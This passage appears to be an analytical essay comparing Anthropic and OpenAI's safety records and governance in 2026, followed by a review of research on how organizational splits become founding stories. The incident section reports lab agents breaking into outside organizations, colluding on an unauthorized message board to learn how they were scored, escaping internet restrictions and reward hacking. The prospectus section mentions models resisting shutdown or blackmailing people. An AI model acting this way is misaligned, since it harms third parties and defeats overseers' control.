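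Kaplan's argument follows from Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than its competitors. If it is, a pause by Anthropic alone makes it more likely that a less careful lab builds AGI first. But this was already true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and was behind OpenAI. By 2026, Anthropic's models had become powerful enough for the pledge to matter, and the company had far more to lose from a pause. Someone who relied on the pledge in 2023 could reasonably feel misled, even if the new policy is better.

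The leadership condition also gives Anthropic several ways to avoid pausing. It would not have to pause while in second place, however dangerous its model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each failed to keep the lead for long, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* observes, so Anthropic might meet the condition for only a few months. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether it was ahead, much as OpenAI was to decide whether a rival deserved help under the merge-and-assist clause.

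Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also weakened their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and some of them made their promises depend on what competitors do. If every lab waits for the others to pause, none will, but conditional promises could still lead to a joint pause if someone brought the labs together and each could check that the others had stopped. Anthropic's new policy therefore makes more sense if the company works hard for such an agreement.

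OpenAI and Anthropic both kept much of the structure around their promises but dropped the rule that would have restricted them most. They differed mainly in who could hold them to their promises. OpenAI needed to satisfy two state governments before it changed its legal form, while Anthropic could rewrite its own policy whenever it liked.

### The Pentagon dispute

A company's conduct is better evidence of its principles when an unprincipled company would have acted differently. The example Anthropic's supporters cite most is from early 2026, when the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. In the message to staff in which he called OpenAI "mendacious", Amodei treated the deal as another instance of behavior he had seen in Altman.

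The Pentagon then banned Anthropic, which fought the decision in court. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October the company still listed the Pentagon among its business risks. Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of principle than a published policy because the company had good reason to expect it to hurt its business. The government is a large customer and can make trouble for a company in other ways.

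The refusal's actual cost is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Its reputation for standing up to the Pentagon may even have helped sales. Anthropic was also advertising itself as the healthier alternative to OpenAI at about this time, so it had a brand to protect as well as a principle. But its executives could not have known that the company would keep growing so fast, and a firm that cared only about money would probably have taken the safer course and signed.

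The dispute was about the terms of military work. Both companies once banned such work but had dropped their bans by 2026. The US government used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to media reports cited in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

A *Washington Post* report linked Anthropic's technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 girls on the first day of the war. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about it, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision (Krishan, 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

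If that is so, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons governs who gives the order to fire but does little to ensure that the person chooses the right target. A tired officer who approves a long list of targets from an AI system would still comply with the limit. Amodei's answer also suggests that Anthropic can't always tell whether a military customer is following the company's limits. The experts who graded Anthropic for the Future of Life Institute criticized its "questionable military engagements" and recommended stronger safeguards.

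That April, Anthropic also gave up revenue, at least for a while, by releasing Mythos, then its most powerful model, only to a handful of trusted organizations. It did so because the model was so good at finding security flaws. OpenAI did something similar in September, when it limited the strongest cyber tools of its model GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

### When the labs' own agents broke into other systems

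Between July 11 and 13, 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI realized four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

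METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case.

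OpenAI's incident was much larger, and its victim noticed before OpenAI did. Anthropic's incidents were smaller but more numerous, and it disclosed them about three months after the earliest one. Anthropic may have known in April and been slow to tell the public, or its monitoring may have missed the breach until the Hugging Face attack made every lab check its records. Neither possibility supports a claim to be much more careful than OpenAI.

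Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This kind of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

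OpenAI soon paused work again after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on September 20 and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. It reported that OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

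A few days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Shelving it was commercially costly because OpenAI's competitors were releasing new models at the time. It was the clearest case in 2026 of either company putting safety ahead of a product.

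The restraint did not last long. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #195* on November 19, less than eight weeks after the report about its predecessor. OpenAI may have fixed the problem. An outside test in December found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model on the tasks it was given, but a model that doesn't cheat on its tasks could still access things without permission.

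Both labs stopped important work for weeks in the summer of 2026 without waiting for the whole industry to stop, and neither collapsed. A lab can therefore survive a short pause on its own. Kaplan's argument for rewriting Anthropic's policy applies better to a long pause, such as the old policy might have required if nobody knew how to make the next model safe.

### The calls to slow down

Amodei and Altman both promised to let in outside evaluators. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also called for companies to agree on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate, but he didn't commit Anthropic to slowing down on its own. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's delay of a model as an example of a lab acting alone.

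The calls came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. In a late September Associated Press report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke asked what companies had to gain by warning that their own systems could endanger humanity, and linked the warnings to a wish to shape AI regulation. A leading company would benefit from rules that slow its competitors. But both labs have begun to let outsiders inspect their work, which they would have little reason to do if they wanted only such rules. OpenAI announced its evaluators in November. Mowshowitz called them "somewhat embedded", which suggests that OpenAI had given them less access than Amodei proposed.

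OpenAI also published a measure of how well its basic models predict text, and suggested that others use it to track progress and help set the pace of development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* lists this among the developments of early December. A shared measure would be useful in any agreement to slow down, because companies would need a way to check that they were keeping to the agreed pace.

Neither lab has visibly slowed its releases. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the same month as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. The calls to slow down could still be sincere, since both companies said they wanted everyone to slow down together, and a lab can release models quickly while it trains their successors with more care. But the calls had led to little visible change by the end of the year.

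### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so the wording deserves more weight than an interview. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the founders' letter, which describes Anthropic as a "deeply values-driven organization" and says they founded the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

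The L.A. Times counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose", which stands for developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. But Anthropic adds that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve this purpose.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO prospectus to risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down, blackmail people to stay in operation, or enter other organizations' systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited the recent cyber incidents as an example of unintended results.

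CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who points out that companies commonly list many risks when they go public. They do so partly to protect themselves if something goes wrong, so the list may not reflect unusual candor. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, found the document too mild. He thinks the company treated the danger of extinction briefly, played down its willingness to pay for safety, and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

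Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI help build better AI in an accelerating loop, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In the same document, Anthropic admitted that this could produce new models faster than it can test and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money for a race toward more independent AI while admitting that safety may fall behind. Amodei can reply that he is asking for rules that would slow this race for everyone, but until such rules exist, the plan he has presented to investors is to win it.

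### Whether Anthropic would slow down alone

Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow the pace of AI only as part of an industry-wide effort. This matches the policy Anthropic adopted in February. But the company also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't accept similar limits.

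Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an IPO that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, goes further than the prospectus, and he attached no condition about who was in the lead.

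Anthropic could follow both Amodei's promise and the February policy by holding back an unsafe model for as long as it takes to make it safe, without slowing its research in general. But if that took two years and rivals kept going, the promise would require Anthropic to wait, while the policy would let it proceed as long as it was not the leader. The policy is probably the better guide to what Anthropic would do, because it is more detailed and Anthropic wrote it after considering this case.

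Anthropic's accounts give some idea of what waiting would cost. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion is due within twelve months. Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected roughly $79 billion more from the share sale. Together, these would cover the $70 billion about three times over, even with no revenue.

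If Anthropic paused for several years, its sales would probably start to fall soon after it stopped releasing new models. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Shareholders who had paid for rapid growth would be unhappy long before the money ran out. Whether that would matter depends on who controls the company.

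OpenAI does not yet face pressure from public shareholders, though its private investors expect a return. Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised", and OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 and see how investors treat Anthropic.

### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic arranged its shares so that the public can't take control. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out most of the design, and Mowshowitz explains some of the rest:

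| Who holds the shares | What they can decide | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders together, through one Class F share | 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, including the directors whom the Trust does not choose | None from this share |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through Class T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, four of seven | None |
| Other employees, through Class E | Certain limited matters | None from these shares |
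| The public, through Class A | One vote per share, but the founders can always outvote them | Yes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google, through Class N | Almost nothing | Yes |

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which created the Trust to help balance profit against its public purpose. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors.

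The L.A. Times objected that Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have no voice and must trust seven founders to do right by humanity. Limiting shareholders' power is partly meant to protect the lab from commercial pressure. A fund that wanted quick returns could buy every public share and still be unable to force Anthropic to release a model. Safe Superintelligence has not publicly described any comparable protection against its investors, and OpenAI's protection comes from the nonprofit that appoints its board.

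Protection against the founders, as opposed to investors, depends on the Trust. Its directors could in principle outvote the founders' directors and dismiss Amodei, but Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. An employee's voting power on such questions depends almost entirely on how many shares he or she has pledged to charity. The Trust would become the stronger party only after enough founders had left.

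Employees might decide a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive and the Trust, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it lost because nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Anthropic employees who sided with their chief executive wouldn't need to make such a threat, because they would have votes. Employees who thought the founders had become reckless could instead refuse to join them and leave the Trust in charge, so the arrangement checks the founders only if staff are willing to do this.

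An older criticism is that the Trust is weak whatever its formal powers. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a post that calls Anthropic's governance opaque and open to investors' influence. The post also criticizes the Trust for choosing at least one director with no visible focus on existential risk. The new share structure partly addresses the concern about investors, but not the one about expertise. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

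In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk a majority of OpenAI because they feared a dictatorship. Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the vote, close to Musk's proposed 51.2 percent. They must share that vote and can't use it to choose the four directors the Trust elects, so nobody at Anthropic has the personal control that Musk has over SpaceX and xAI. Still, a small group of people who trust one another could run Anthropic for many years, and two of the seven are brother and sister. Outsiders have to rely on the founders' characters more than the Trust's existence might suggest.

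### What the independent ratings measure

The best-known outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's index, which the nonprofit publishes about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

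| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | F (0.65) |

Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, ahead of Google DeepMind. OpenAI's grade had slipped from a C+ in the previous edition, and xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh. Safe Superintelligence was not among the nine companies graded. All three companies in the table got their lowest or joint lowest grades in existential safety, the concern that most of these labs were founded to address. The panel considered the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate".

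Anthropic and OpenAI are 0.38 points apart, slightly more than the difference between a C and a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven experts put Anthropic ahead or a few raised its average with high grades. The method also rewards openness. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and a company that publishes a lot gives the panel more good practice to find in the other areas, though also more to criticize. According to NDTV, xAI didn't answer the survey, which may have lowered its score.

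The institute also has a point of view, having published the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed, and it wants companies to take the risk of human extinction seriously. Mistral, which came last, said the framework didn't suit its approach of letting anyone download its models. A reader who thinks extinction is unlikely might weigh the areas quite differently, but Anthropic would still be ahead of OpenAI on current harms.

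The main limitation of the grades is that the panel considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so they don't reflect the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's breaches, the training pauses, the shelved model or the prospectus. Most of this newer information could raise or lower either company's grade. The panel did know about the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, and urged the company to reverse it. It also urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the internal group that advises on safety.

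The main conclusion of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it. This applies to Anthropic too. A company can rank first among the labs while its own standards fall, if the other labs' standards fall faster.

Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a tracker in December 2026 that compares AI models on 17 tests. One measures reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without really doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent.

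The test used only 25 scenarios, so the small difference between OpenAI and Anthropic may not mean much, but the difference between both of them and xAI is too large to dismiss. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations, but its co-founder Zico Kolter has served on OpenAI's board, which is a reason to want independent confirmation of the result. Google's models were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and Anthropic's were close behind.

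### Which differences hold up

The evidence is strongest for the gap between xAI and the two larger labs. Experts who read documents and engineers who tested models separately reached the same conclusion, which fits Grok's earlier public behavior. The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Musk founded xAI on the claim that OpenAI couldn't be trusted to build a safe and honest AI, but the available evidence suggests that xAI has done considerably worse than OpenAI.

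The panel's grades and Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company had to describe its structure in detail, are decent evidence that Anthropic is modestly ahead of OpenAI in openness and governance. Its lead may shrink if OpenAI publishes its own prospectus in 2027 and investors and journalists can compare the two.

Little evidence supports the stronger claim that Anthropic's models are safer. Agents from both labs have broken into real organizations, and which lab does better on published tests depends on what the tests measure. Counting incidents wouldn't settle the question either, because a lab that watches its agents closely will find more incidents.

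The record also doesn't show which company gives up more for its principles. Anthropic refused a government's terms, and OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a month before it was due to go on sale. The companies were under different pressures, and neither faced the other's choice in the same form. OpenAI did sign with the Pentagon, but nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model so close to its release.

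The original accusation against OpenAI was that its leaders were dishonest, and no index grades honesty directly. The panel comes closest in finding that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI give the public reassurances that don't match how their companies sell products or lobby on new laws. It didn't include Anthropic in that finding. However, it finished collecting evidence five months before Anthropic's shares went on sale, so it couldn't have considered Amodei's promise that day to take as long as safety required.

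## How a founding story can shape what employees believe

In December 2020, seven people told OpenAI's staff that they were leaving, and they went on to found Anthropic. Anthropic now employs thousands of people, and nearly all of them know about the split only secondhand. Most of OpenAI's current staff learned the same way why its founders wanted a rival to Google.

Researchers have studied how a quarrel among a few people can become a conviction that many people share, but not in AI labs. Their studies of churches, a political party, colleges, manufacturers and an advertising agency each covered one or two steps in the process: why a group splits, how its account of the split survives, how newcomers come to take that account personally, and how it affects their judgment. None followed one organization through all four steps, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

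### Why groups split

In 1991, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, the Italian Communist Party split into two parties. Sani and Reicher interviewed 26 members of the new parties for *When consensus fails* (1998). The members argued in different ways about what the old party had stood for, but they all presented their own faction as true to it and the other as a departure from it. Musk and OpenAI have similarly each claimed to be loyal to OpenAI's founding purpose in 2015, so an outsider learns little from the claim itself.

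Sani and Reicher argue that people who share an identity expect to agree about what it requires. Members can disagree over details, but if some of them think a colleague's position would change what the group fundamentally is, they can't treat it as just another opinion, and they start to see two groups instead of one.

Sani and Reicher next studied opponents of women priests in the Church of England. *Contested identities and schisms in groups* (2000) analyzes a video and a booklet that the campaign group Forward in Faith produced for a rally. The campaigners thought that ordaining women changed the essence of the Church, both by altering its doctrine and by cutting it off from other Christians. Their plans to fight from inside or to leave depended on whether they expected the Church to let them make their case. This material shows how the campaign's leaders wanted their followers to think,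 but the followers may have thought differently.

*Should we stay or should we go?* (2002) tested the idea on 211 Church of England officials who opposed the ordination of women. Their answers fit a sequence:

1. An official thinks a new rule changes something central to the Church.
2. He concludes that the change has subverted the Church's identity.
3. He feels unable to voice dissent, and no longer sees the Church as a single body.
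4. He intends to leave.

The officials said they intended to leave, but many people who intend to leave an organization never do. It is also uncertain whether they felt ignored before they decided to leave, because someone who has already decided to go may start to describe his superiors as unwilling to listen.

In Sani's 2005 refinement of the model, members who think their group has betrayed its identity are likely to leave if they also feel unheard. Amodei's last months at OpenAI fit this well. He believed Altman had given away the company's most unusual safety promise, and he asked for a veto over releases and a direct line to the board, both of which would have guaranteed him a hearing.

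Mazzuca points out in her doctoral thesis, *Leave or Remain?*, that the model doesn't explain why the same betrayal drives out one member and not another. Her answer is moral outrage. In a survey a few days before the 2016 Brexit referendum, she found a link between outrage and the intention to leave the European Union, and she found the same link in another survey nine months later. In a third study, she manipulated anger and contempt, two parts of outrage, separately and found that contempt made people want to leave the group but anger did not. If this holds for companies, employees who feel contempt for their chief executive are more likely to leave than those who are angry at him. But it may not hold, because leaving a company usually means finding another job, unlike voting to leave the EU.

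Groups also tend to split where they were already divided. Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From fault line to group fission*, ran three experiments, one with a written scenario and two with small groups doing tasks in a laboratory. After a conflict, the groups split along the boundaries between existing subgroups. Amodei's "pandas", who had their own nickname and Slack discussions, were such a subgroup well before they resigned.

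*Diversity, dissent, and fragmentation in the #MeToo movement* suggests that a movement can fragment when its members share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it. Strong commitment to the aim may make a split easier. *A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms* examined support for leaving a moderate group to join an extreme splinter group in six studies, and the pilot studies found more support among people committed to the goal in question. A lab that hires people for their devotion to its mission may therefore be hiring people who will leave if another lab seems to serve that mission better.

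Leaving together also differs from quitting individually, because a lab could lose many researchers one at a time without producing a competitor. *When "we" leave "them"* (2019) reports two studies, with 284 and 261 participants. They found that people who support a schism want the subgroup both to leave and to form a new group, and that the psychological processes that predict this support differ from those that predict one person's departure.

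### How a quarrel becomes a justification

For *The formation of breakaway organizations* (1999), Dyck and Starke interviewed people at 11 organizations that a group had left to start a new one. The splits went through six stages: relative harmony, the development of a new idea, change, resistance, intense conflict and exit. A different event moved people from each stage to the next. First someone introduced conflicting ideas, then the ideas gained legitimacy, other members became alarmed, views polarized, and finally the departing group found a justification for leaving.

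Dyck and Starke also studied three organizations that had avoided a split. In these, members went through an event that brought them together instead of one that polarized them. They ended in what Dyck and Starke call "dissonant harmony", still disagreeing but in one organization. Three cases are too few to show how often reconciliation works. But the two outcomes diverged late in the process, after members were already resisting the change.

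A founding story probably begins with the final event, justification. People who are about to give up their jobs or their church need a reason they can defend to themselves and to anyone they hope to take with them. The reason may be true, but they have selected it from months or years of mixed grievances, and they need it to be convincing.

After a split, the two sides often disagree about what the fight was over. *Upheavals in Congregations* (1996) compared 11 self-governing congregations with the 11 that their former members had formed. The splits were mainly about governance and doctrine. Members who stayed were more likely to remember a conflict about authority, while those who left were more likely to remember one about doctrine. Accounts of Anthropic's founding differ in a similar way. OpenAI's managers suspected Amodei of using safety to gain power, while Anthropic's founders talk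 about safety, vision and honesty.

People can accurately remember a lab's founding split as a dispute about safety or as one about power. John Sutton and Mark Chaves studied schisms among American Protestants between 1890 and 1990, and argued that churches divide when leaders try to centralize control, not over doctrine alone. First Things' *Sources of Schism* gives their example of the Plymouth Brethren, who split in 1848 over who could take communion and whether every congregation had to follow the same communion policy. A dispute over who decides when a model is safe to release is likewise about both safety and power.

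The breakaway congregations prospered right after the split while their parent congregations struggled, but the two groups' performance converged over time. Employees who joined a breakaway in its first good years could easily take its success as proof that the founders had been right. The later convergence suggests that some of that success came from being new.

### Companies that began with a disagreement

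Founders in other industries also leave because their employers won't listen to them. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) gives short histories of nine carmakers, 13 Silicon Valley chip companies and eight laser companies, all started by people from existing firms in the same industry. It traces eight of the nine carmakers to disagreements at the parent company, and it lists a strategic disagreement, a management conflict or personal tension for all 13 chip companies.

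Breakaways in the chip industry produced more breakaways. Eight employees left Shockley's company in 1957 to form Fairchild Semiconductor, which produced 24 spinoffs. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, and Jerry Sanders left the next year to found AMD. A top engineer then left Intel to start Zilog, and a division manager left AMD to start Cypress. These founders mostly left over quarrels about transistors, stock options and distant owners. The dangers of AI are therefore not needed to explain why AI researchers often leave one lab to found another, though those dangers let the founders offer a more serious reason for leaving.

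Klepper and Thompson's histories share a weakness with founding stories. They draw partly on the founders' own testimony, and for cars and chips they cover leading spinoffs. The histories mostly leave out companies that failed quickly after quarrels in which the parent company was right.

They also built a mathematical model of the decision to leave. A firm chooses a strategy *x*, and its value is *A* − (*x* − θ)², where *A* is the most it could be worth and θ is the best strategy, which nobody knows. Each manager sees imperfect evidence about θ and tells the others his estimate. The firm then adopts a weighted average of the estimates. A manager whose own estimate differs from the firm's strategy by Δ believes the firm is losing Δ² in value. He leaves when Δ² is at least as large as *k*, the cost of starting a new firm.

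Suppose *k* is 9. A manager 2 units away from the firm's strategy loses 4 and stays, but a manager 3 units away loses 9 and leaves. If investors reduce *k* to 4, the first manager leaves too. Investors now put billions of dollars into AI labs that have no products, so much smaller disagreements may be enough to lead someone to start a new lab.

The managers' continued disagreement is hard to explain, because reasonable people who share everything they know, and who agree on how reliable each person's evidence is, should reach the same estimate. Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better information and that his colleagues can't tell. In an earlier paper, they assumed instead that everyone is overconfident about his own evidence. In either case, a dissident would feel sure that he sees something the others have missed, and his new employees are likely to hear only that he was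 right.

Some founders leave so they can continue to work the old way. In *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, Thompson and Chen point out that many spinoffs carried on with old ideas that the parent company was abandoning, and they model a team divided over whether to switch. These founders can say that the parent company changed and they did not, which is close to Musk's complaint about OpenAI.

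### How the story lasts

Founders' ideas about who they are can affect an organization from the start. *In the beginning* (2017) followed nine new ventures, each with several founders, that were trying to revive local towns. It concluded that the founders' social identities shaped how they first organized the work. That helps explain why a belief can persist after someone first expresses it. OpenAI's founders, for example, wrote their fear of private control into its articles of incorporation.

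The sociologist Burton Clark studied how such beliefs survive for decades. In a 1970 book, he developed the idea of an "organizational saga" by comparing the histories of three admired American colleges, Antioch, Reed and Swarthmore. In an article two years later, he defined it as "a collective understanding of unique accomplishment in a formally established group." A saga starts from real events, but Clark thought it also needed believers to be more than a history of those events.

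In Clark's account, a strong leader usually began the saga. After the leader had gone, senior professors who believed in the college's special character protected it. Students could point to distinctive courses and customs, and alumni defended the college from outside. In an AI lab, early employees, safety policies and former staff could sustain a saga in the same way. But Clark chose three colleges that had succeeded, so his cases can't show how often founders try to create a saga and fail.

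A saga also leaves things out. *History of Higher Education*, a teaching site, asks students who have read Clark what such stories might omit and why that might matter. When Anthropic's founders explain why they left, for instance, they don't mention the fight to keep Brockman off the language-model project.

Joanne Martin and her colleagues raised a different doubt in 1983. They compared stories people told about a range of organizations and found the same few plots repeated. In one, a senior person breaks a rule and a junior employee has to decide whether to enforce it. Others concern whether the boss is human, or whether someone at the bottom can rise to the top. The researchers called this the uniqueness paradox, because people often used nearly identical stories to show that their own organizations were unique.

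The founding stories of these AI labs share a plot, in which a small group sees that a leading developer can't be trusted and starts a lab that will do better. Such a story can be true, since powerful people do sometimes deceive their colleagues. But an employee who finds her lab's story convincing because it seems unique should know that staff at a competing lab may have heard a very similar one.

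### How the story becomes personal

An employee can know the founding story by heart without caring about it. In a theoretical paper in 1989, Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael applied social psychologists' work on group membership to the workplace to explain how an organization becomes part of a person's sense of self. They argued that people identify more strongly with an organization when it seems distinctive and prestigious, and when they are conscious of a rival group. A story about leaving an untrustworthy competitor could make a lab seem distinctive and prestigious, and keep its employees conscious of a rival.

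Mael and Ashforth published a six-item scale in 1992 for measuring how strongly people identify with an organization. Respondents rate, for example, how far they agree that criticism of the organization feels like a personal insult and that they usually say "we" when talking about it. Mael and Ashforth surveyed alumni of a religious men's college. Alumni who saw the college as distinctive and prestigious identified with it more, and those who identified more were more likely to give it money. Competition with other colleges, however, had no clear connection with identification. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that a rival makes employees more loyal, although rivalry between AI labs can involve accusations of endangering humanity, which are rare between colleges.

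In a 2005 meta-analysis of many earlier surveys, Michael Riketta found that people who identified strongly with their organization were considerably less likely to say they intended to leave. They were also more willing to do helpful work beyond their formal duties, but identification was only weakly related to how well they did their required tasks. These correlations don't establish that identification keeps people in their jobs, because good pay or a considerate manager could make someone both identify with a company and stay.

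Selection could produce many of the same patterns, since people who already hold a belief may be the ones who join or stay. Congregations that left the United Methodist Church in a recent split tended to be more alike in their beliefs, according to Duke Today's *Congregations Hold More Diverse Views After Split in United Methodist Church* (2024). Their clergy were also more conservative as a group than the clergy who stayed. Yet nearly a third of the congregations that remained were predominantly opposed to same-sex marriage, so many people who agreed with the leavers didn't go. A visitor to a breakaway congregation might credit the preaching for agreement that resulted mostly from who had left.

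### How loyalty can affect judgment

In surveys reported in 2010, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell asked working people how willing they would be to act unethically for their employer's benefit, such as by hiding damaging information about a product from customers. Identifying strongly with an employer predicted willingness only among people who also believed strongly in returning favors. This suggests that loyalty becomes risky when employees feel they owe the organization something. Respondents were describing themselves, so they may have understated their willingness to behave badly.

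OpenAI's founders appealed to this sense of obligation in 2015 when they raised each recruit's salary and asked for a personal promise to ignore counteroffers. There is no sign that the bargain led anyone to act unethically.

Loyalty may also affect which criticisms people are willing to hear. *Social Identity and Dissent* describes experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis. People who identified strongly with their own side were more willing to break its norms when doing so also meant opposing the other side's norms. Participants punished people more heavily for deviating toward the other side, and strong identifiers were especially severe. An employee of a breakaway lab might therefore find it easier to argue for a stricter safety rule than to argue that the lab her founders left has a better one. Political camps are more hostile to each other than most companies are, so the effect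 at work could be much smaller.

People who identify strongly with a group may still criticize it. *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* distinguishes members who break a norm because they have stopped caring from those who challenge it because they want to change it. It predicts that strongly identified members will speak up when they think a norm is harming the group. Whether a devoted employee defends or fights a bad decision may depend on which she thinks threatens her lab more, the decision or the criticism of it.

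### How employees turn against their leaders

A founding story can also become a standard that employees hold their leaders to. Sandra Cha and Amy Edmondson described in 2006 how employees at a small advertising agency became disenchanted with a chief executive who had inspired them with talk of shared values. The employees had read more into the values than he meant. When he made decisions that he thought were consistent with the values, such as changes that came with growth, some employees felt betrayed and attributed the decisions to hypocrisy. They seldom told him, so he had little chance to explain himself.

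This is one agency, and a different chief executive might have noticed sooner. But the same thing could easily happen at a lab whose founders accused someone else of dishonesty. Its employees have learned to see a broken promise as a sign of bad character. When their own leaders revise a policy, they may draw the same conclusion, sometimes correctly, without looking for a more innocent explanation.

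Disenchanted members of an organization can keep believing in its ideals. *The faithful rise up*, a qualitative study of committed Catholics who became activists, describes how they stayed attached to what the Church stood for while rejecting parts of the organization and trying to change them. Amodei's group seems to have gone through something similar at OpenAI before giving up on changing the company.

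### One new hire

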